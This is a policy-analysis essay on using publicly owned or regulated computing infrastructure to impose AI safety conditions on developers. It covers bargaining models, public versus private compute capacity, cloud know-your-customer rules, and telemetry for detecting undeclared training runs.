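# Using Public Computing Infrastructure to Impose AI Safety Conditions

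## What public compute is and how conditions could be attached to it

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Public compute is the share that a government owns or pays for and then allocates to users, mostly university researchers and smaller companies. The United States, Britain and the European Union all have such programmes. Because advanced AI needs a lot of compute, a government could offer developers machines, or land to put them on, if they accepted safety conditions such as testing their models for dangerous abilities. A government that supplies nothing itself could seek the same result by regulating the private companies that sell compute, perhaps as it regulates electricity companies.

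Safety conditions on public compute would work only if they meet four requirements. A government must be able to attach them, and important developers must accept them even when they can buy or build compute elsewhere. Someone must also be able to detect breaches, and someone must be willing to act on them, which may mean cutting off a large and well-connected customer.

### Why AI takes so much computing power

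Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms (the procedures a computer follows to learn from the data) and compute. Developers use compute in two phases. During training, a model processes large amounts of text, images or other data, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, until the outputs improve. During inference, the finished model answers questions or carries out tasks for users. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular models give so many answers that inference accounts for most AI compute. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90 per cent of its workload. A developer therefore needs compute both to build a model and to sell its use, and a condition could apply at either stage.

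More compute has consistently produced more capable models, and developers have added it quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures to November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 AI chips. The biggest sites draw close to a gigawatt of power, roughly what a million American homes use, and take about two years to build.

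Few organisations can pay for this. Some frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current ability, own their data centres. Most AI developers rent from cloud companies, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China.

### Compute as a point of control

The argument for using compute as a lever is that it is easier to control than data or algorithms. Anyone can easily copy a published dataset or algorithm, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A chip, however, is a physical object, and while one customer is using its processing power, nobody else can. Whoever holds the chip can shut a user out, as a last resort by disconnecting the network or the power. Large collections of chips are also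 hard to hide, since they fill buildings the size of several football fields and need industrial cooling. Production depends on very few companies. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

Compute is easy to count as well. The usual units are the chip-hour (one chip working for one hour) and the single arithmetic operation. An operator can multiply the number of chips a customer used by their speed and running time to get an upper limit on the operations performed. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, relied on such counts. It required US developers to notify the government about models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations a second would take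 just under twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of the US Code.

A count of operations is a poor guide to danger, though. Sastry and colleagues treat training compute as only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms produce more capable models on the same chips, and a small specialised model may be dangerous while using little compute. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what runs inside it. These gaps remained two years later. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main policies that invoke hardware or compute controls assume that the technical means exist without demonstrating it.

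Private industry owns most AI compute. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, points out that owners tend to restrict access to a resource that is "trivial to meter and to deny", and that a shared pool is an exception somebody has to build and defend. A government that wants to attach safety conditions to compute must therefore first gain some control over it, as an owner, as a landlord or funder, or as a regulator.

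### Owner, landlord and regulator

The owner of a computer decides who may use it. Britain's AI Research Resource is a set of publicly funded AI computers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia superchips, according to SETsquared (2025), a university enterprise partnership. Researchers can apply for up to 10,000 chip-hours through one route, equivalent to using the whole machine for a little under two hours, and small and medium-sized companies can apply for up to 20,000 through another. The American counterpart is the National AI Research Resource. In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools supercomputers across member states. Since its rules changed in 2024, it has run "AI Factories", which offer that capacity to European users for training AI.

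The owner can set legal conditions on use through the access contract. Under the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Access Terms and Policies*, users of Isambard-AI see the terms when they first log in and cannot reach any system until they accept them. The centre records the date they accept, as evidence in case of a dispute. Its *Acceptable Use* policy bars any activity outside the scope of the project for which it granted access. A safety condition could be added to the same document as another clause. But the contract binds only those who apply for time on the machine, so how much a government can demand depends on the developer's outside option, meaning the best alternative source of compute available to it if it refuses.

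A landlord or funder supplies something that the operator of the computers needs, and can attach conditions through a clause in a lease or a term in a grant. Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), dealt with private AI data centres on federal land. The Departments of Defense and Energy would impose the contractual obligations, according to a White House fact sheet in the archive of The American Presidency Project. PolicyRisk's summary of the order, which shares the order's title, says companies had to meet security standards, give the government access to models for national-security uses and report who was investing in the site. They also had to sign an agreement on research and evaluations with the AI Safety Institute, then the US government's body for testing AI models. President Trump revoked this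 order too, in July 2025. A lease binds the company that signs it, but its terms reach that company's customers only if the lease requires the company to pass them on.

Isambard-AI belongs partly in this category, because the state pays for the machine and a university runs it. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard AI Project Description* describes a government grant to build and operate it from October 2023 to December 2029. The grant terms in the centre's *Schedule 1* require the University of Bristol to carry out due diligence on third parties that help deliver the project, and to spend the money for the purpose stated in the offer letter. So a minister who wanted a safety condition at Bristol would put it in the grant and have the university copy it into the access terms.

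A regulator acts through a statute and the rules that an agency makes under it, so it doesn't need to own or pay for anything. The statute and rules apply to every provider within their scope, including those that want nothing from the government. One such rule took effect in the United States on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

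In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, says the rule aims to stop foreign customers from remotely renting chips that they may not import. The rule does not require anyone to test a model, but it makes a private company's supply of chips depend on whom it serves, which is the basic mechanism a safety regulator would need.

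### Evaluation, logging and identity checks

An evaluation is a structured test of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The revoked lease terms included an evaluation condition, which made an agreement with the AI Safety Institute a requirement for leasing a federal site. Executive Order 14110 had a narrower requirement, that developers of the largest models share the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails.

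Logging means keeping records of who used how much compute, when and for what kind of work. Operators already keep many of these records for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, judge that such data would probably let a provider tell training from inference and add up the compute a customer has used, without reading the customer's code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required US cloud providers to report to the government whenever they knew that a foreign customer was using their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity.

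The same proposal contained a detailed know-your-customer (KYC) check. KYC, a term from banking, means verifying who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do, both before and during service. The bureau wanted providers to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to log in. Providers would also have had to identify each account's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and verify the identity of any who were foreign. American customers would have given the same information, but providers would not have had to verify it. Providers would have needed a procedure for refusing accounts that failed verification or monitoring them more closely, and would have kept records for two years after an account was closed or last used.

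Progress was slow. A presidential order called for the identity checks in January 2021, and the Department of Commerce asked for comments that September and proposed the rule in January 2024. The policy tracker AGORA, in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, still listed it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

Every duty in that proposal fell on the operator, even though the information concerned the user. A condition on the user governs what the user does with the machine, such as staying within the approved project or submitting a model for testing before release. A condition on the operator governs what the operator does about its users. Heim and colleagues divide the operator's possible duties into securing the systems, keeping records, verifying what users claim and enforcing the rules by restricting access. Identity checks and logs suit the operator because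 it already has most of the information. Evaluations are harder to assign to the operator because it cannot confirm that a user ran a particular test unless it can see the user's code and data.

A company such as Google or Meta that trains models in its own data centres is both user and operator, so an operator's duty to check on its customers becomes a duty to check on itself. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such internal use anyway, so that a company cannot escape them by declining to call itself a customer. The company would still have no independent checker, however.

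### What a public utility is

A public utility is a business, typically in electricity, water or gas, that provides an essential service under close government oversight. Such businesses have high fixed costs. Building a power network is very expensive, but connecting one more house to it is cheap, so a large established company can usually undercut a newcomer and may end up with no rival, leaving customers without an alternative. In exchange for keeping its protected position, the company usually accepts price regulation and a duty to serve, which obliges it to supply any customer who meets its published terms. Those terms and prices make up the tariff, which the company files with the regulator or the regulator approves.

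Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025), in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, propose regulating cloud computing as a public utility. They note that a single large data centre can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold nearly two-thirds of the world market. They compare the discounts that cloud companies give to favoured AI developers with the secret rebates of up to 50 per cent that American railroads once gave to Standard Oil. They would start with the state commissions that already oversee utilities, which would enforce open pricing, equal treatment of customers and interoperability, so that customers could move between providers. They argue that compute suits this kind of regulation because it is easy to meter and a provider can sell it to everyone on uniform terms. They acknowledge, however, that no one has successfully applied public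 utility law to a new industry in decades.

Their proposal concerns prices and private power, not AI safety, and in one respect it conflicts with imposing safety conditions. They complain that Amazon suspended the social network Parler from its cloud after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, a decision they think no private company should make alone. Safety conditions, however, depend on a supplier being able to turn some customers away. Under a duty to serve, the supplier could do that only if the regulator allowed it, most simply by making the safety condition one of the published terms that every customer has to meet.

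## How much bargaining power public compute gives

When a government offers public compute with safety conditions attached, a developer compares the offer with its outside option. If it signs, it then weighs the burden of keeping its promises against the risk of breaking them. An inequality describes each decision.

### When developers sign, and when they comply

Let *b* stand for the advantage of public compute over the developer's outside option, measured in money and before any conditions. If a free allocation saves a company £1 million that it would otherwise spend on renting the same chips, *b* is £1 million. Let *c* stand for everything the conditions cost the developer, including staff time, delay and lost sales. A developer that refuses the offer gains nothing from it, and one that accepts and complies gains *b* − *c*. An honest developer therefore accepts only if

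*b* ≥ *c*

A company may need compute badly and still have a *b* close to zero, because *b* measures only what the company would lose by getting its compute elsewhere.

Once a developer has access, cheating may pay better than complying. Let *g* be what it gains by cheating, *p* the chance that someone detects it, and *L* what it loses if that happens. It complies only if

*p* × *L* ≥ *g*

With a 10 per cent chance of detection, a £1 million penalty deters only cheating that would gain the developer £100,000 or less.

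If the only penalty for cheating is expulsion from the public machine, a developer that cheats can lose at most *b*. If it cheats by skipping a required test altogether, it saves all of *c*, so compliance requires *p* × *b* ≥ *c*. With a one-in-four chance of detection, *b* would have to be at least four times *c*. A developer that never meant to comply pays no compliance cost and can lose no more than the advantage it gained by joining, so it never does worse by signing than by staying away. A long list of signatories would therefore be weak evidence of compliance unless the penalty went beyond expulsion.

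Compliance also costs some developers far more than others. For an evaluation, *c* is roughly *t* + *q* × *R*, where *t* is the cost of running the test, *q* is the developer's own estimate of the chance that the result will block or delay its product, and *R* is what it would then lose. A developer with a harmless model has a *q* near zero and pays little more than *t*. One that suspects its model could help with cyber-attacks has a high *q*, and one with a large business has a high *R*. As a government makes the conditions stricter, *c* exceeds *b* for these developers first, so they leave, and the developers who still use the public machine are those who least needed testing.

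There are exceptions. A company that would run the same evaluation anyway has a *c* close to zero, however powerful its models are. A careless developer may sign because it wrongly believes its model is harmless, and the evaluation could then catch the mistake. But a developer that suspects a problem with its model and can get compute elsewhere has good reason to leave.

### How much compute governments have

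Most developers can get compute elsewhere. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems, each with at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system when it started work. Companies held 40 per cent of the total performance in 2019 and 80 per cent in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20 per cent. The leading company systems became 2.7 times as powerful each year and public systems 1.9 times, so the ratio between them doubled about every two years. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at the US Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. By March 2025 it was Colossus, owned by the AI company xAI, which was more than 50 times as powerful as Summit and had 200,000 chips and hardware costing about $7 billion.

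The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. They say their coverage of Google's own chips is limited because Google uses them internally and publishes little about them, so the true public share may well be lower.

Isambard-AI is Britain's most powerful public machine, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a call for applications from UKRI, the country's main public research funder. If each of its 5,448 superchips counts as one H100, Colossus 2 has about 275 times its capacity. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the TOP500 list of supercomputers in the year to November 2026. The list relies on voluntary entries, so it leaves out many company machines.

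Several other public machines are smaller. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 4,480 H100s for MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, 1,528 superchips for Arrhenius in Sweden and 2,560 for Venado, an Energy Department machine at Los Alamos. The biggest public systems include JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia superchips, and the Energy Department's El Capitan, with more than 40,000 AMD chips. Even El Capitan's chip count is only about 3 per cent of Colossus 2's total in H100 equivalents.

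Governments plan to build more public compute. The British government has committed over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030, according to its science and technology department (DSIT 2026). *UK public-sector AI compute*, a website that tracks these machines, puts current capacity at 22 AI-exaflops and the target at 420. (An AI-exaflop is 10¹⁸ low-precision operations a second.) At the site's conversion rate, the target equals about 106,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2 as it stands in 2026. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it wanted to fund AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, so each would be about the size of the British target.

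Public operators also divide their machines among many users. Salmon reports that 43 British universities ran 414 projects on the AI Research Resource in its first phase. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million chip-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of what the machine could supply in a year if every chip ran continuously. Each project could ask for between 50,000 and 1.4 million chip-hours.

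The largest allocation would run 160 chips for a year. Pilz and colleagues' figures for Colossus imply a theoretical maximum of 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip. At that rate, the allocation would allow about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in Executive Order 14110. The whole of Isambard-AI would need seven months at full speed to reach 10²⁶. Conditions on these allocations would therefore apply to research projects and smaller models, but developers would train the largest models elsewhere.

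### Checking the British demand figures

One British study appears to give public compute a larger role. According to Salmon, Technopolis, a consultancy the government hired, estimates current UK demand for AI compute at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and expects it to reach 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of current demand for advanced compute. If so, conditions on public machines could already apply to about a seventh of advanced AI computing in Britain.

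These numbers are inconsistent, however. A chip running continuously supplies 8,760 hours a year, so 33 to 40 billion hours would require 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s. All the American frontier data centres that Epoch AI tracks have about that many in total, the equivalent of 4.146 million H100s, according to *UK public-sector AI compute*. At 1.5 kilowatts a chip, the rate at Colossus, the chips needed would draw about 6 to 7 gigawatts. Oxford Economics' *The UK's data centre boom* puts the capacity of all British data centres, for every kind of computing, at 2.9 gigawatts.

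British users can rent chips abroad, so the power figures alone do not rule the estimate out. The 15 per cent share is harder to explain, because it would mean national programmes supply 5 to 6 billion chip-hours a year, and Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million.

The 15 per cent may count users or survey answers instead of hours. Technopolis & London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, the survey behind the study, asked people how they used advanced compute. According to Salmon, Technopolis notes that users of national facilities are probably over-represented. Or the reported hours may be wrong by a large factor. If national programmes supply about one Isambard-AI's worth of hours and meet 15 per cent of demand, total demand is about 320 million hours a year, roughly a hundredth of the reported figure.

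The forecast growth may be more reliable than the totals, since any overestimate or underestimate would probably affect both years in the same proportion. Technopolis expects demand to grow about thirtyfold by 2031, and the government plans to expand its own supply twentyfold by 2030. If national programmes do meet 15 per cent of demand now, their share would fall to about 10 per cent even with the planned expansion.

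### A start-up and a frontier developer

The open access call sets no price on its chip-hours, so this worked example assumes that renting a comparable chip costs £2 an hour. It also assumes that a required evaluation costs £250,000 and that a developer with its own data centre pays 10p per kilowatt-hour for electricity.

Renting the 1.4 million hours in the largest allocation would cost a start-up £2.8 million at market price. If the start-up would otherwise have rented them all, *b* is £2.8 million and it would readily accept the evaluation. It might value the free hours at less than the market price, partly because the government reserves the right to pause access for urgent national work, but it would still accept if each hour was worth at least 18p to it.

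Under subsidy rules, the compute can make up no more than 70 per cent of the eligible costs of a small company's industrial research project, so a company that receives £2.8 million of compute must put in at least £1.2 million of its own money. If the company would have spent that sum on the project anyway, *b* does not change.

Smaller allocations give much less leverage. The minimum award of 50,000 hours is worth £100,000, so a start-up would refuse it if it came with a £250,000 evaluation. An award would have to reach 125,000 hours to be worth as much as the evaluation costs. GovAI, a research organisation, proposed a solution in its response to Britain's Future of Compute Review. Under its system of tiered access, larger amounts of compute would carry additional review requirements.

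The risk of failing the evaluation matters more than its price. Suppose that the start-up with the largest allocation would lose £20 million if the results kept its product off the market. It would accept the allocation only if it thought the chance of that was below about 13 per cent. Otherwise, it would rent chips privately and skip the evaluation.

Suppose a frontier developer with a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could apply on the same terms. Its own chips supply the equivalent of 1.4 million H100-hours in 56 minutes. If it has idle chips, running them costs little more than the electricity, about 15p an hour per chip at 1.5 kilowatts each. The public allocation would then save it about £210,000, which is less than the evaluation costs.

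If all the developer's chips are busy, the extra hours could be worth the full £2.8 million, minus the cost of moving work to Bristol. The fee alone would not deter the developer. But if each day's delay to a new model costs it £10 million, an evaluation that delays the release by just over six hours cancels the gain.

| Developer | Advantage of public compute (*b*) | Cost of the condition (*c*) | Decision |
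|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, 1.4 million hours | £2.8 million | £250,000 plus the risk of failing | Accepts unless it expects trouble |
| Start-up, 50,000 hours | £100,000 | £250,000 plus the risk of failing | Refuses |
| Frontier developer with idle chips | £210,000 | £250,000 plus any delay | Refuses |
| Frontier developer with no idle chips | Up to £2.8 million | £250,000 plus £10 million a day of delay | Accepts only if the delay is a few hours |

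Different prices would change these thresholds but would not close the gap in scale. A frontier developer might still agree to an evaluation because it wanted the results or good relations with the government, but the offer of compute would then have had little influence on its decision.

The start-up that signed may still cheat, for example by faking the evaluation to save £250,000. Suppose the only penalty is losing its remaining hours. At the start of the project those are worth £2.8 million, so a 9 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. Halfway through, the chance must be 18 per cent. Once fewer than 125,000 hours remain, the penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain, because it has less than £250,000 left to lose.

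The government could release compute hours in instalments and require tests during training. The open access call already applies usage quotas over the life of each project. But nobody can evaluate the finished model until training ends, when the developer has used most of its hours. A condition on the finished model therefore needs a penalty that still applies after the allocation ends, such as repayment, a ban from later rounds or legal liability.

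### If compute is scarce

Scarcity makes the outside option worse, which raises *b*. British start-ups want more compute than they can get. In its first three months, the government's venture fund for AI companies received over 200 applications for more than 67 million chip-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is 40 per cent more than Isambard-AI could supply in a year. The open access call uses a partial lottery to choose among strong applications. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offers about 20 small firms up to £400,000 each in credits for commercial cloud services, and provides for a ballot if too many apply.

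Requests for free hours overstate what applicants would pay, since they lose almost nothing by asking for more. Still, a long queue lets the government replace an applicant that refuses its conditions with one that accepts them. If scarcity pushed the rental price from £2 to £6 an hour, the largest allocation would be worth £8.4 million to a start-up that would otherwise have rented the chips, which is enough for the start-up to accept much heavier conditions.

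A frontier developer would gain little from public compute because so little is on offer. Colossus 2 supplies as much compute in 32 hours as Isambard-AI does in a year. Even if the government gave the developer all of Isambard-AI and excluded every university and start-up, it would add less than half a per cent to the developer's existing capacity.

Electricity may be scarcer than chips for large developers. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) reports from official figures that data centres needing about 73 gigawatts are waiting for a grid connection in Great Britain, while those already connected need about 2 gigawatts. Forty of the roughly 315 projects in the queue want 500 megawatts or more each. A government that could offer such a project land and an early connection would have something valuable to trade. But it would be acting as a landlord or regulator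 rather than a supplier of compute, and the developer could still build in another country.

### If governments build more

The British target of a twentyfold increase over the five years from 2025 requires capacity to grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year. That is slightly slower than the factor of 1.9 that Pilz and colleagues found for public systems between 2019 and 2025, and much slower than the 2.7 for leading company systems. At the companies' rate, capacity would grow more than 140-fold in five years.

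The budgets are also far apart. Pilz and colleagues expect the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 to cost about $200 billion if past trends continue. Some British capacity is still at an early stage. In *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*, DSIT asks possible hosts for information about one planned machine and reserves the final decision on how to fund and deliver it.

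Expansion could still give the government leverage over companies in the middle of the market. If the expanded resource had the capacity of 106,000 H100s and ran a single project at full theoretical speed, it could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 11 days. An ambitious company without its own data centre might accept strict conditions for that much compute. But other users would have to wait while the project ran. And by 2030 frontier models will probably be trained with far more than 10²⁶ operations, since training compute for leading language models has been growing fivefold a year.

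A government could also bind companies while they are small. Sovereign AI's *Procurement*, a page on the fund's offers to companies, says that a small number of strategically significant AI companies can use the national machines, and some applicants say they are building frontier models. The contract could require a start-up to evaluate its later models as well, including those trained elsewhere. But a founder who expects to reach the frontier would count those future evaluations in *c* today, so the most ambitious companies would again have the strongest reason to refuse. Once a company had outgrown the public machine, the government could no longer threaten to withdraw compute and would have to enforce the contract in court.

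Governments can also add capacity without building anything. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, counts vouchers for commercial providers as a form of public compute and cites India's IndiaAI mission as an example. The British cloud credits work similarly. A start-up confident of passing a £250,000 evaluation would gain by accepting it in return for a £400,000 credit. But voucher holders compete with private customers for the same chips, and a developer that dislikes the terms can pay the provider directly.

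### If every provider sets the same terms

If every provider required the same evaluation, a developer could avoid *c* only by doing without compute. It would therefore accept if *V* ≥ *c*, where *V* is the value of having any compute at all, and almost every AI company would meet that condition. This would give a government far more leverage than scarcity or expansion. But the leverage would come from the law that bound private providers, and public machines would contribute only their small share of the market.

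The law would also have to cover nearly every provider. Suppose one large provider is exempt and charges 10p an hour more than the others. A start-up that needs 1.4 million hours can avoid the £250,000 evaluation by paying that provider an extra £140,000. The start-up would prefer the evaluation only if the exempt provider charged over about 18p an hour more than the others. The law would also have to cover developers' own data centres, since no outside supplier could enforce the terms there.

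Most governments would find it hard to apply safety conditions to all AI computing because so much of it is in other countries. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the United States hosts about 75 per cent of AI supercomputer performance and China 15 per cent, while Britain, Germany and Japan have only small shares. Customers can use many of these systems remotely, so a British start-up that disliked British terms could rent computing power in the United States. Britain would therefore need American cooperation to achieve an effect similar to that of an American rule, which would cover most of the world's capacity.

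Public machines could help prepare such a law. Start-ups and universities could try out an evaluation requirement on these machines before a regulator applied it to private providers, and researchers could use them to design better tests. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's project description already lists research on reducing frontier risks, "particularly AI safety", among the purposes of Isambard-AI's grant.

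## What a compute operator can check

Safety conditions deter cheating only if the chance of detection is high enough, and that chance depends on what the operator of the machines can see. An operator can identify its customers with some effort and can measure their compute use quite accurately. But neither a customer's identity nor its compute use shows whether its model is dangerous.

### Who the customer is

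In 2023, American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips but not from renting them over the internet. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed identity checks to close this gap and to show the government who was building frontier models. Egan and Heim argue that a government can control rented compute more precisely than exported chips. Nobody can recall a chip after exporting it, but a cloud provider knows how much compute each customer uses and can cut off access at any time.

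The proposed checks on compute customers are based on those used in banking. A company that wanted a large amount of compute would give the provider proof of incorporation, its registered address, its tax number and a list of its directors. It would also name its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would compare these details with government registers, ask what the compute was for and find out whether the customer planned to sublet it.

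The full check would apply only above a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4. That threshold would have covered a handful of developers. The provider would keep a running count of each customer's chip-hours and send warnings at points such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few customers to come near the threshold, because frontier developers use far more compute than anyone else and usually have to negotiate such large orders with a sales team.

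Providers would then report any customer that matched a high-risk profile written by the government. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, being on the US Entity List of organisations under export restrictions, and requesting far more compute than the leading models need. The government could order a provider to pause or end its service to a customer that broke the rules. A provider could also refuse large amounts of compute until the customer confirmed that it followed any safety practices the law required, so other safety conditions could be added to the identity check. But providers would have to fear a penalty for skipping the checks, and banks at first had no such fear.

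Identity checks establish a customer's name and owner, but a customer with bad intentions may still pass them. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and went undiscovered for a long time. This is a good objection to relying on identity checks to stop hackers, who may need only a few rented servers. It is a weaker objection to a scheme limited to frontier training, where a false customer would need a convincing company history and enough money to rent thousands of chips.

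### The American proposal

ITIF's objection applied to the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal because its identity checks covered foreign customers of every size. American providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers carry out the checks. If an investigation found links to malicious cyber activity, the Commerce Secretary could have restricted or banned accounts held by a particular foreign person or by customers from a whole foreign jurisdiction. Providers could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that they had a good programme for preventing abuse.

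The Bureau of Industry and Security reported that the department had received 21 comments on its earlier request for ideas. Most commenters expected the rules to burden providers, and some thought hackers would get round them. Feldgoise and Dohmen, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, responded more favourably to the proposal itself in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. They supported the identity checks but advised the government not to require reports on AI training until allied countries had agreed to similar rules.

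The department had probably not completed the rule by late 2026. An unofficial tracker's entry for the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, saved in February 2026, shows no final rule. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the legal basis for the reports on AI training, but not for the identity checks, which came from the January 2021 order.

The export rule of November 2026 gives operators that want advanced chips a reason to trace who owns their large customers. Its licence requirement also applies if a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in a listed country, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule does not require operators to find out what American customers are doing.

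### How much compute the customer used

A provider's billing system records the type and number of chips each customer rents and for how long. Heim and colleagues consider these records very difficult or impossible for a customer to falsify, because the provider allocates the machines. Providers also monitor power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters working. Some record how busy each chip and its memory are.

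From these records, an operator can estimate the number of operations a customer performed:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer's work achieves in practice. Suppose a customer rents 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. With a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip and a utilisation of 34 per cent, the total is

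60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

Heim and colleagues estimate that a developer using the same number of chips for the same duration, at the same utilisation, would reach roughly 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. Their example implies a peak speed of only about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. At 10¹⁵, about 38,000 chips would be enough. A rule based on a threshold would therefore have to specify which chip speeds operators should use, or customers near the threshold could dispute the result.

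An operator that has only the bill can assume 100 per cent utilisation, which gives an upper limit of 4.7 × 10²⁶ operations in this example. The final training run may have used much less than the customer's total, because developers also run experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that the total is perhaps two to four times the compute used in the final run. Billing records are therefore more useful for ruling out that a customer crossed a threshold than for proving that it did.

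The operator can also track the rate of use. A developer willing to train for 18 months could reach 10²⁶ operations with about 6,200 H100s at the same utilisation. A rule that applied only to clusters of tens of thousands of chips would not cover that run.

### What kind of work it was

The customer with 60,000 chips might have trained one large model, trained many small ones or run a finished model for the public. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to stand out because tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns, and send or receive little internet traffic. In interviews, six commercial providers said they often already collected this kind of usage data to understand and improve their services.

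In 2024, the evidence that workloads could be recognised automatically came from research clusters. Classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, had reached 95 per cent accuracy at telling ten types of AI model apart in a dataset of more than 3,000 workloads from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Heim and colleagues warned that a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed classification that customers could not game as an unsolved problem.

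Two years later, Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested classifiers against deliberate attempts to disguise training. They recorded nine built-in readings from Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It recognised 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else.

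Even that error rate could produce many false alarms. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are undeclared training runs and the rest are not training. If the same rates applied, the classifier would catch 99 of the training runs and wrongly flag about 300 other jobs, so three in four alarms would be false. The operator could avoid most of the false alarms by checking only jobs that used thousands of chips.

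Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. They grouped the disguises into 20 families and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. On average, it detected 95.2 per cent of these unfamiliar disguises, or 92.2 per cent when the tests included disguises from attackers who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. Against those attackers alone, it detected between 43 and 87 per cent.

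Disguised training was much easier to detect when it ran on several chips at once, with detection rates of at least 99.6 per cent. This is encouraging because large models need many chips. But the largest test used only eight, so the result may not hold for clusters of tens of thousands.

Training is hard to hide because it takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text. The program must work out how to change the weights as well as produce an output. A customer can spread this extra work out or mix it with other tasks, but cannot train the model without it.

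### Whether the readings are genuine

All these results assume that the classifier receives genuine readings. A cloud provider can read the counters on its own machines, because a customer controls only its own software. A frontier developer that owns its data centre controls the whole system and could send a regulator false readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say that such a data centre would need tamper-resistant counters, a secure channel for the readings and protected monitoring software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) says that current chips provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and investigates whether timing and memory measurements could help when both the chip and its host computer are untrustworthy.

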